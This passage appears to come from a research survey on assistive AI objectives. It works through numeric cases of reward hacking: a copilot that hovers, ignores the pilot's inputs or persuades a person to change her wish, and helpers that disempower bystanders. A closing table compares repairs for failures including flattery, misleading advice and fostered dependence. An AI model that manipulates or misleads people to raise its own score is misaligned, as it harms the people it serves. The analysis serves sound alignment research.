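Hovering for 20 steps at 3 bits a step yields 60 bits of empowerment, and landing is worth 10, so a copilot that maximizes only empowerment hovers. If the copilot instead weights landing by p, its confidence in the goal, and hovering by 1 − p, then at a p of 95% hovering scores 3 and landing scores 9.5, so it lands. Below 86% confidence it still hovers, which is sensible while the goal is unclear.

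However, this score also rewards ignorance. At 50% confidence, the copilot earns 30 by hovering, which is more than it could ever earn by landing. It therefore gains by ignoring the pilot's inputs, unless something other than the copilot determines p.

**When both parts fail together.** In the hall, suppose the helper can persuade the woman that she would rather stay where she is. If the goal part of the score follows her new wish, it pays 10 as soon as she stays. The empowerment part pays 3 bits a step for 100 steps. With weight c on empowerment, the totals are:

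Open the door she wanted: 10p

Persuade her to stay: 10p + (1 − p) · 300c

Persuasion scores higher for any positive c unless the helper is completely certain of her goal. Both parts reward the same influence, so neither restrains the other.

Bystanders would probably fare no better under a mixture of empowerment and goal inference, since both objectives leave them out. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* did not test a mixture, but it tested each objective separately. In its generated layouts, helpers that could only push boxes disempowered the bystander in 43% of cases with empowerment and 49% with goal inference. The rates were 56% and 61% for helpers that could also pull, and 31% and 58% for helpers that could move any box.

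Du and colleagues' gridworld and the apple games also compare several care proxies in one environment, but none of these studies tests whether a repair for one proxy works for another. Most entries in the table are therefore based on argument, and the exceptions are marked "proof" or "experiment". In the trusted policy column, "partly" means that the repair works to the extent that the trusted policy avoids the failure. Soft maximization has no column because it would get "partly" in every row.

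| Failure | Path-specific objective | Short horizon with approval | Staying near a trusted policy | Mixing empowerment and goal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to commitment | Yes, if her position is marked | Partly | Partly | Yes, once her goal is clear |
| Reward for indecision | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Misread goal | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Rigged learning | Yes (proof) | Yes, in a similar case (experiment) | Partly | No |
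| Changed preferences | Removes the incentive (proof) but not all drift (experiment) | Removes the incentive for slow changes (proof) | Unclear, as there may be no single true reward | No |
| Divisive posts and flattery | No | No | Partly | No |
| Harm to bystanders | Only harm used as a means (experiment) | Only if the overseer counts them | Yes, in simulated traffic (experiment) | No |
| Levelling down | Yes, if the better-off person's payoff is marked | Only if the overseer objects | Partly | No |
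| Misleading advice for an influence reward | Only by canceling the whole bonus | No | Partly | No |
| Dependence | Worse, if her strength is marked | Yes, if the overseer values practice | Partly | No |
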